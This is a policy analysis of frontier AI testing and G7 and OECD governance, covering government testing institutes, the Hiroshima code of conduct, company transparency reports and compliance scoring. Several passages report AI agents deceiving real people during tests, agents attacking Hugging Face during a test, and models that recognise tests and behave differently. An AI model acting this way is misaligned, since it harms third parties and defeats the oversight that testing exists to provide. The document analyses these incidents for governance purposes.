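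Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. Developers have handed over unreleased models, switched off safeguards and helped testers use the models. A company acting under a legal order might do only what the order required. But a company can stop cooperating voluntarily when its interests or its government's wishes change. Kelly noted that when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British institute missed a pre-release test of one of the company's models for the first time. A law like the EU's gives the regulator a right to examine models, but the regulator still needs skilled staff to learn anything from them. The best arrangement is probably day-to-day cooperation backed by a legal right to test that officials rarely need to use.

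Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix a fault before criminals can use it. Testing after release lets officials see how people use the model and whether an update has made it more dangerous, as happened with the newer version of Mythos Preview. Governments need both, but even a perfect test just before release would have come too late for the July incidents.

A government that tests a model has to decide how much of the results to publish. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. The British reports on Mythos Preview avoid this by leaving out instructions. They give the success rates, the number of attempts and the weaknesses of the test, which lets other researchers check the reasoning and lets a bank decide how urgently to improve its defences. If a government publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem,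 found one and kept quiet, or never tested the model. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the American centre had stopped publishing.

**Government staff or outside auditors.** Government testers can use classified information about real threats and don't depend on the developer for their income, but they depend on politicians, as the American centre has found. Outside auditors can work for several governments and may be able to pay more for specialists, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A draft bill by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would partly address this by having the government license auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the American centre. Transformer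 thought the bill had almost no chance of passing in the Congress then sitting.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model during development, so they could notice a problem months before a government with a 30-day window. They could also watch how the company uses powerful models internally. After its July incident, the British institute warned that harm may come from agents working inside a developer or testing body, as well as from people who misuse public models.

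Evaluators who work inside a company can also become too friendly with its staff, or see only what the company chooses to show them. The value of the two pledges depends on who selects the evaluators, which systems they can examine and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

The auditor that the White House accord requires has a narrower job than an embedded evaluator, who follows a model through its development. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the accord's December deadline without admitting any embedded evaluators. To check whether both companies have acted on their September pledges, officials could ask them for the evaluators' names, start dates and contract terms.

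### Comparing results between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is meant to let governments rely on each other's tests. Canada, for example, would not need to repeat a British test, and a developer would not have to supply the same model to ten governments. Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. Its members run joint tests and write guidance on how to test well, but the network does not approve models.

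Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had run three joint tests by July 2025. In the first, they tested the same model on two different software platforms and recorded exactly how they worked, so that they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which was meant to find better ways to test models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). This matters to a country like Japan because a safeguard that works in English may not work in Japanese.

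The third joint testing exercise covered agents. The AI Security Institute lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because they take many steps, and a small difference early on can lead to a completely different result.

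The British results of May 2026 show how much one setting can affect a test. The institute normally limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Two governments using different token limits could therefore accurately report different results for the same model on the same task.

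Two institutes that want to compare results should at least agree on the exact model version, which safeguards are on, the token limit, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and what counts as a success. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a best-practice document that the network has since published and that its members discussed in Seoul. Shared methods would also help smaller institutes, which could each take one part of a test.

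### Where testing fails

Testers often have too little time. They can start hundreds of runs at once, but people still have to work out what happened in each one. After the July incident, British staff needed several days to go through 122 runs, even with software to search the records. If the developer changes the model during a 30-day review, the testers may end up having tested a version that nobody will use.

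A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use and so hide a danger, or it may behave worse because it thinks the people it is deceiving are fictional. The British institute could not establish when the agents in July knew they were dealing with real people, and described the evidence as mixed. Testers can make simulations more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but neither method removes the doubt.

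Finally, testers who find a danger usually can't stop a release. The British institute can only advise the developer and ministers, and the American centre has no more power than that. Transformer reported that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government forced them offline in June, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more. In the EU, however, the Commission can take a model off the market. Elsewhere, a government could agree with developers in advance which results will delay a release and for how long. Without such an agreement, a company can release a model on schedule even after testers tell it the model is dangerous.

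## Agreeing a common text in the G7

If each G7 government makes its own deal with developers on which test results should delay a release, a company could get seven different answers on whether to delay the same model. The members try to prevent this by writing a common text. The text can't stop a release, so its value depends on how much the members agree to ask for and on who acts on it afterwards.

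### How the members write a text

The presidency picks the year's priorities and the other members respond to them. In 2026 France organised the work into seven ministerial tracks, including one for digital affairs, and planned regular meetings of almost 60 working groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry.

Each leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates the summit texts. In France the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally does this job, with a senior foreign ministry official as deputy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* explains that sherpas and ministers do much of the bargaining at meetings before the summit.

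On technical subjects, officials often draft a text in a working group, their ministers approve it, and the leaders may then adopt it.

G7 members usually decide by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents' *About G7*. A single government that objects to a sentence can therefore hold it up until the others cut or soften it. Drafters can try to keep the sentence by adding "where appropriate", dropping the deadline or moving the point to an annex.

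The G7 has no permanent staff, so it relies on the OECD for research and for work that has to continue when the presidency changes hands. On AI, the OECD first surveyed the opportunities and risks for the members and later helped them design a way for companies to report on how they follow the code of conduct.

### Three types of text

| Text | Who issues it | What the other members accept | Example |
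|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement or communiqué | All the leaders together | The full wording, as a political promise by each government | Statement on AI, Kananaskis, June 2025 |
| Ministers' declaration | All the ministers in one field | The full wording, within those ministers' responsibilities | Foreign ministers' declaration, Paris, November 2026 |
| Chair's statement or summary | The presidency | Nothing, unless they separately agree to it | Digital ministers' meeting, October 2026 |

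A leaders' statement carries the most weight because leaders can give orders to every ministry. A digital minister can't promise money that the finance ministry controls.

A text's opening words usually show which type it is. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) begins "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers" and lists all seven countries and the EU's representative. The October chair's statement on AI security raised the option of a high-level group of specialists, as 春夏冬 reported, but the other members did not promise to create one.

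A presidency can still use a chair's statement to keep an idea under discussion until the other members are ready for it. A document's label isn't always a reliable sign of whether the members agreed to the text. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) describes the chair's summary from the 2025 summit as "agreed" and counts commitments in it, so a reader needs to check whether the members accepted the wording.

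### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The ministers had until the end of the year to hold discussions, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that advises governments.

On 30 October the leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, as the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* reported. The code gives developers more detail on how to pursue the aims stated in the principles. On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a "comprehensive policy framework", which combined the code with principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de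 la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the framework as a promising sign that the members' policies are moving closer together.

The table restates in plain words the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The last column covers what someone without access to the company could check.

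| | What the developer should do | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test for risks and reduce them at every stage, using both its own staff and independent testers | Partly: published results are visible, but the quality of the tests is hard to judge |
| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, and fix the problems | Partly: a reward scheme for finding flaws is public, but internal monitoring isn't |
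| 3 | Publish what each significant new system can and can't do, with test results | Yes |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and the public | Partly: only the recipients see what a company shares privately |
| 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies for managing risk | Partly: anyone can read the policy, but not see whether staff follow it |
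| 6 | Protect weights, servers and data against thieves and disloyal staff | No |
| 7 | Mark AI-made content, where technically feasible, so that users can recognise it | Yes: anyone can test the output |
| 8 | Give priority to research on safety and other risks | Partly: papers are public, but budgets usually aren't |
| 9 | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Partly: projects are visible, but not what the company gave up for them |
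| 10 | Help develop international technical standards and use them | Partly: a company can show certificates and its work in standards bodies |
| 11 | Manage the quality of its data and protect personal data and intellectual property | Partly: outsiders can look for leaks, but rarely see the training data |

An outsider can fully check only two of the eleven actions, and even on those a company can argue that marking its content wasn't feasible or that a new version wasn't a "significant" release. In 2025 Google defended Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the first version experimental, and that defence would work as well under the G7 code as it did under the Seoul commitments. Protecting model weights matters more for security than most of the other actions, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

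The members agreed so quickly partly because the United States had already done much of the drafting. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI noted that the code built on the White House commitments of July 2023, which the company had signed. Each of the eight White House commitments has a close counterpart in the code. The G7 added written policies for managing risk, work on international standards, and protection of personal data and intellectual property.

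The code is also more specific than the White House list about what to test for. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. It also names models that copy themselves or train other models. Few officials worried about that in 2023, but by November 2026 AI that helps build AI was the main reason for the British institute's warning to Andy Burnham. The code asks developers only to "devote attention" to the risks it names "as appropriate".

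The word "appropriate" appears more than 30 times in the code's eleven actions. Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because the code also invites universities and public bodies to endorse it, and a small laboratory doesn't need the same defences as OpenAI. But the code answers few of the six questions a drafter should ask. It doesn't define the most advanced systems by size or ability, and it sets no dates or penalties. Under its firmest passage, it is unacceptable to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the code doesn't explain how to measure those risks.

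### Leaving room for law and for voluntary action

The hardest question for the members was whether companies should face legal duties. In October 2023 the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, while the United States was relying on promises it had just collected from companies. Kirton contrasts an American "innovation-first" approach, in which the market largely regulates itself, with a European "ethics first" approach built on heavy regulation. He was writing in 2025, after President Trump's return. The gap already existed under President Biden, though it was probably narrower.

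The drafters dealt with the problem in two sentences. In one, they accepted that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to putting the actions into practice. In the other, they asked companies to follow the code while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A European official could read the code as a stopgap until the AI Act took effect, while an American official could point to the word "governance" and conclude that voluntary arrangements were enough.

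The wording on monitoring is just as flexible, and governments could cite it whether or not they wanted checks. The members commit to developing proposals for tools that would hold companies to account, but two lines later they say they "may explore to develop" monitoring mechanisms.

The United States and the European Union probably could not have agreed on a text without this ambiguity. The agreement gave US and EU officials a shared list of subjects, so a company could prepare much of the same material for both. But a company can comply with one government's reading of the code and fall short of another's, and nobody has the authority under the code to decide which reading is correct.

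### The Friends Group

Japan's presidency ended in December 2023, but Japan kept promoting the code. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida presented the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The group is voluntary, and its members support the spirit of the process. More than 49 countries and regions had already joined, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*.

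The Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports 66 members by March 2026, when the meeting took place. A parallel Partners' Community for companies and international organisations began in February 2025 and had 38 members a year later.

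*Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this growth as the code's "implementation" spreading to the Global South. Membership is weak evidence of implementation, because a country can join without passing a law, testing a model or getting any company to report. Most members have no frontier developer on their territory, but they could still give the code some force as customers, for example by requiring companies that sell AI to the government to publish the reports described in action 3.

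The Friends Group gives more countries a place to discuss the code and learn how others use it, but these countries joined after the G7 had written the text. They can ask for changes when the G7 reviews the code, but the consensus rule gives them no veto over the result.

### From safety to prosperity

Italy's presidency in 2024 mostly continued Japan's work. In their Apulia summit communiqué, the leaders promised to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the same three adjectives the code uses. They also promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes, five months before governments founded the international testing network. They welcomed work on a reporting framework for the code and planned a "brand" to identify organisations that voluntarily take part in the framework.

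The French Foreign Ministry later described the brand as a mechanism to certify companies that successfully apply the code. As the communiqué describes it, however, a company could earn the brand just by taking part in the reporting, so a customer would be wrong to treat it as proof that a model is safe.

The emphasis changed under Canada's presidency in 2025. The G7 (2025) called its statement from the Kananaskis summit "AI for Prosperity", and most of it is about getting small businesses and public services to use AI and about finding the energy to run it.

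| | Code of conduct, 2023 | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it describes good AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Secure, responsible and trustworthy |
| Dangers it names | Weapons, cyber attacks, self-copying models and others | Risks in general, including to human rights | Pressure on energy grids, lost jobs, exclusion of poorer countries |
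| What it says about the code | Sets out eleven actions | Prepares a way to monitor it | Promises to raise awareness of the reporting framework |

The word "safe" appears only once in the Kananaskis statement, in the title of an action plan from the year before. The code of conduct appears only in the last line of the annex.

Kirton's count of commitments shows the same change. He found that 21 of the 24 AI commitments (88%) made at Canada's 2018 Charlevoix summit dealt with risks, compared with 8 of the 47 (17%) in the Kananaskis AI statement. The numbers depend on judgement; for example, he counts a promise to help small firms use AI as recognising risks because it mentions personal data and intellectual property. But a stricter definition would lower the Kananaskis figure further.

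Trump was president in both 2018 and 2025, so his presence alone doesn't explain the difference. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the leaders had barely discussed how to govern frontier models, and linked this to a wider international shift away from AI safety. Canada also had good reason to avoid arguments. It replaced the usual long communiqué with short statements on separate subjects. Global News reported that Emmanuel Macron praised Mark Carney afterwards because he "held the group together".

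The Kananaskis text contained nothing new on weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, although the models had become much more capable since 2023. A defender could argue that the leaders had no need to repeat the code because the reporting framework was already running, but that would explain only why the text is so brief about the old commitments. Digital ministers returned to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological and radiological weapons in Paris in May 2026, according to Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026).

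### Scoring the governments

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, checks whether members do what they promise. It chooses about 20 commitments from each summit and looks for public evidence of action by each of the seven countries and the EU. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the eight scores and converts the result into a percentage:

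> percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of +0.5 therefore becomes 75%. This makes the percentages higher than many readers would expect. If all eight members had started work on a promise and none had finished, they would score 50%.

The latest results are in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the year to 1 June 2026. Members averaged +0.61, or 80%, on 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. On investment in AI programmes for small businesses, six members scored +1 and Japan and the United States scored 0, for an average of +0.75, or 88%. A commitment to use AI in energy systems also scored +0.75.

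The next table combines these two results with the four earlier assessments Kirton lists and the Apulia score from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025).

| Summit | What members promised | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Retrain workers and develop their skills | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Win partners for an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
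| Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima Process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Make AI support equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Invest in AI programmes for small businesses | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems | 88% |

The seven average about 91%. Kirton, who had only the first four, concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. Seven results are too few to support such a broad claim, especially as the researchers chose which commitments to assess. *G7 France*, the group's publication for the 2026 summit, gives an average of only 74% across 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects in general.

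Compliance has also fallen. The average for all subjects was 96% after Hiroshima, 92% after Apulia and 80% after Kananaskis. The American score for Apulia dropped from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, and Trump replaced Biden in between. The score for the AI commitment didn't fall, but the overall drop suggests that a new president may not keep the promises a predecessor made at a summit.

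Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the companies became safer. None of the seven commitments in the table requires a government to change what a developer does before releasing a model. Members got full marks for Hiroshima because their ministers set up the process, and they would have got the same marks if every company had ignored the code. A government can also score +1 for a programme it would have funded without the summit.

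To find out whether the code made models safer, researchers would have to study the developers. They could compare testing, security and incidents before and after October 2023, and compare companies that follow the code with those that don't. Isolating the code's effect would still be difficult, because the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and new laws affected many of the same companies at about the same time.

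### The case for a small club

Seven governments can agree faster than sixty. The G7 published a code about five months after setting up a working group. According to the French Foreign Ministry, the members' shared support for democracy, human rights and free markets also helps their leaders talk frankly. Frankness matters when they are discussing a model flaw that an enemy could exploit.

The G7's members also produced about 45% of the world's output in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a developer would find it hard to ignore a rule they all enforced. Outsiders can adopt a G7 text too, as the 66 members of the Friends Group have done.

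The first objection to the G7 is that it leaves out most of the people its decisions affect. A hospital in Kenya can suffer a cyber attack from a frontier model as easily as one in Italy, and may have less money for its defences. At Kananaskis the leaders wrote that they had heard developing countries' concerns about "disruption and exclusion", but those countries had no vote on the response. The presidency can invite them to the summit, but guests are not parties to the text. At Apulia, for instance, a separate chair's summary covered the session with the guests, as the Embassy of Italy in Ottawa's *Apulia G7 Leaders’ Communiqué (Borgo Egnazia, June 13-15, 2024)* (2024) shows.

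Exclusion matters less for technical questions, such as how to protect model weights, than for questions of fairness, such as who gets access to a model that can repair software flaws. The G7 could also reduce the problem without giving up its speed by sending drafts to the Friends Group and publishing the group's comments.

The second criticism is that consensus produces whatever wording the most reluctant member will accept. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Practicalities and Principles of Consensus* argues that on climate policy the G7 repeatedly compromises its principles to keep its most powerful members. It cites the missing communiqué of 2025 as proof that consensus had become impossible. That goes too far, since the leaders did agree on AI and several other subjects that year, but their agreement on AI supports the milder criticism that the most reluctant member limits the wording.

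The code suggests that the United States has the most influence over a common G7 text. In 2023 the G7 could ask developers for eight things because the US government had just asked for the same eight. Two years later the US government wanted to talk about growth, and the common text was about growth too. If this pattern holds, a G7 text on AI will rarely go much further than existing American policy. It can still be useful, because it spreads American practice to other countries and gives later governments a record to cite.

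The alternative is a stronger text that fewer important governments sign. In February 2025, according to Kirton, the United States and Britain rejected the statement from the Paris AI summit, which the EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted. Four months later the two countries joined the Kananaskis statement. That gave it the support of the United States, the government with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but the G7 leaders asked very little of either company.

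Members can both agree a modest text with the United States and sign a more demanding one with whoever is willing, as Canada and France did with the Paris call of November 2026. Having both options will matter more in 2027, when a member that wants a G7 text on testing or incidents will first have to persuade the Trump administration to put the subject on the agenda.

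## Having companies report against the G7 code

Most of the actions in the G7 code take place inside companies, where outsiders can't see them. In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. Companies that choose to take part answer in writing, and the OECD publishes their answers in full on its website.

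### Who may report, and what the OECD checks

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest independent study of the scheme (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). An organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may submit a report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. When the study was written, this excluded companies from 13 members of the Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates. China also meets none of the three conditions.

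The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. In its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD matched each section to actions in the code:

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Publishing information about AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
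| Company governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Labelling AI-made content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Benefits to people and the world | 4 | 9 |

One part of one question covers how companies protect model weights. They may answer at any length, and may describe a single model or the whole organisation.

OECD staff check only that the company comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says staff do not assess whether the answers are true. The company itself attests that its answers are accurate. It then appears under the scheme's "brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

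The OECD can remove a company that gave false information or acted against its own report. But since OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, someone else would usually have to catch the company first.

The pilot rules require a new report at least every 12 months. When the OECD launched the second version in May 2026, it used softer wording and "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all published their first reports on 15 April 2025 and their second on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. Anthropic's second report is labelled "Q2 2026", so it may describe the company as it was before the July incidents.

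### Who has reported and who hasn't

Nineteen organisations reported in the first batch in spring 2025. The total reached 25 by the end of the year, a figure that Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, gave at an industry meeting in 2026. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, nine Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the result modest for a project of the world's leading economies.

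The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms. It has more multiple-choice questions, and it separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, the OECD's public table listed 35 reports dated 2026, 31 of which had appeared on 2 October. Cohere had reported for the first time. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from 2025 had reported again, but Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks had not.

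Neither year includes a report from Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Mistral's absence stands out because it is France's leading model developer, and ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP. The French presidency evidently recruited other companies.

The G7 leaders also missed a chance to press for more reports. France invited executives from Meta and Mistral to the Evian summit in June, weeks after version 2.0 launched, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

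### What analysts found in the first reports

In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which compares what 20 organisations wrote under each of the seven headings. WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) carried the main findings:

- **Risk assessment:** Many organisations test their models by simulated attack and use AI tools to study how the models behave. Large technology firms are further ahead, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole.
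- **Security:** Leading developers are taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.
- **Disclosure:** Companies increasingly see sharing information about risk management as a way to build trust and learn from one another.
- **Content labelling:** Watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools are still uncommon outside some large firms.

The last finding is probably the most reliable. A company that had a watermarking tool would want to mention it, so its absence from a report is fair evidence that the company doesn't have one. The favourable findings on testing and security are based on companies' own descriptions, which nobody had checked.

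Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. If the legislation did influence them, some of the good practice in these voluntary reports may be due more to law than to the G7.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme, and received 110 replies to a survey. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Many did not say whether they had already adopted a practice or only planned to. The organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results. The OECD's wording partly caused these problems, since many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and a company could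 answer yes without explaining how.

About half the survey's respondents had heard of the scheme but didn't know it in detail. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness is probably lower among the businesses that buy AI. The Brookings Institution, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That could have made the researchers gentler on the large companies, though they criticised those companies for revealing less than they could.

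### Reading two answers to the same question

Action 1 of the code calls for both internal and independent testing. To find out whether developers do this, the OECD asks each company how it tests models before deciding they can leave development.

The table lists the main claims in the answer from OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models, and Apollo and METR are independent organisations that test models.

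| OpenAI's claim | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| METR and Apollo tested o1 | Yes: both can confirm it, and OpenAI links to a document with their findings |
| It has worked with the American and British testing institutes | Yes: the institutes can confirm it |
| Researchers may look for flaws under its reward scheme | Yes: the scheme's terms are public |
| More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, examined GPT-4o before launch | Partly: OpenAI links only to its own account, so a researcher would have to find the testers |
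| Its own testing is "rigorous" | No: this is only an assertion |
| Outside tests inform its decisions about models | No: it gives no example of a result that changed a decision |
| It "may" repeat tests periodically | No: OpenAI could do nothing and the sentence would still be true |

The answer shows that OpenAI used both internal and independent testers, which is a large part of action 1. It leaves out how many serious faults the testers found, how many OpenAI fixed before release, how long METR and Apollo had to test, and who could have stopped the launch. The main example is old, since GPT-4o had been on sale for almost a year.

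In an earlier answer, OpenAI explains that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them before any further development. This is closer to a real threshold, but OpenAI does not explain there what counts as sufficient.

Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence directing the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of the questionnaire this way. Of the 16 questions on risk and security, the company answered 15 by pointing to its own pages and the other with "yes". Bogen and colleagues counted 10 pages in Anthropic's report, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's.

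Referring readers to a website is a problem because the company can change it at any time, although Anthropic could reasonably object that the information is public and that copying it into another form helps nobody. Most of the answers point to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of Anthropic's hub, which now mentions California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. A reader who follows the reference today therefore finds a different text from the one Anthropic relied on in April 2025, and can't easily tell what has changed.

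A longer answer can still leave out the important point. The OECD asked whether companies test in secure environments. OpenAI replied that it does, and listed restricted staff access, logs and security monitoring. These measures help to keep out unauthorized people and record what happens during testing. OpenAI didn't mention preventing a model from getting out, but the OECD hadn't asked about containment, so the company had answered the question fully. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

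### Open answers or fixed measures

An open questionnaire makes it easier for very different organisations to take part. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, could mark several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Small firms may lack the staff for long technical forms, and companies of any size may dislike being graded. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues.

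Reports that are hard to compare put the more careful developers at a disadvantage. If a bank can't tell from two reports which company tests its models better, the better company gains little from reporting. Companies with weak practices benefit, because a clear comparison would expose them.

Version 2.0 makes answers easier to count but not necessarily more informative. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's 100 largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that the OECD still doesn't ask which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses each risk. A company could therefore describe its procedures at length without naming a risk. The study found that 71 of the 100 companies had publicly reported some safeguard but seldom linked one to a particular risk. It recommends reporting against a fixed catalogue, such as the 72 practices the US National Institute of Standards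 and Technology lists.

Seventy-two items would be too many for a small firm, and most of them would tell a government little about frontier models. It would be more practical to keep the open form for most participants and add a few compulsory items for developers above a size threshold. For every model released since its last report, a large developer could state:

- who outside the company tested the model, and for how many days before release;
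- how many serious faults the testers found, and how many remained at release;
- what serious incidents the model caused, and how soon the company told the authorities.

None of this would show an attacker how to exploit a fault. European and Californian rules already require the largest developers to document their testing, so the extra work should be modest. Readers would need to interpret the numbers carefully, though, because a company that searches harder will find more faults. Publishing the length of the tests beside the number of faults would make readers less likely to misread them.

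Reports would also be more credible if someone independent checked them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts an auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result. The signatories of the White House accord have to hire an auditor anyway, so they could ask the same one to check their OECD reports. A major incident or a much more capable model should also prompt a new report, since a lot can happen in a year.

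Stricter terms could drive away companies that now report, and Meta and xAI have stayed out without any obvious penalty. If governments in the Friends Group accepted bids for AI contracts only from developers with a complete and recent report, companies that stayed out would lose sales.

### What reporting has achieved, and how to spot an empty report

Before 2025, there was no public collection of answers from OpenAI, Microsoft and a Japanese telecoms company to the same questions about AI risk. Participants told Bogen and colleagues that filling in the form had helped them clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are plausible, especially for firms that had never written down their procedures. Neither the OECD nor Bogen and colleagues showed that a report had delayed a release or made a model safer.

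A reader can often recognise an empty report within a few minutes. These are the main signs:

- The answers would be equally true of a competitor if someone changed the name at the top.
- Links replace the answers, and they lead to pages that the company can rewrite.
- Words such as "may", "where appropriate" and "as needed" qualify every promise.
- The company doesn't separate what it does now from what it plans to do.
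- It names no outside tester and gives no dates or results.
- It admits no fault, delay or incident, even when the press has reported one.
- It doesn't identify anyone with the power to stop a release.

Anthropic's 2025 report relies heavily on links, yet the Future of Life Institute gave the company the highest grade in its 2026 index. A report with little content is therefore a reason to ask a company for more, not proof that its practices are poor.

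## The 2026 G7: access to American models and shared risk

In June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off the other members' citizens from the models. Until then the G7 had mostly discussed how developers should make their models safe. For the other six governments, access was now a more urgent worry than thin company reports. They also wanted to know whether they could rely on getting the models at all, and what the United States might ask in return.

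### The lunch on 17 June

The leaders met the executives on the last day of the summit, at a working lunch that lasted more than two hours. Its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a summit, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

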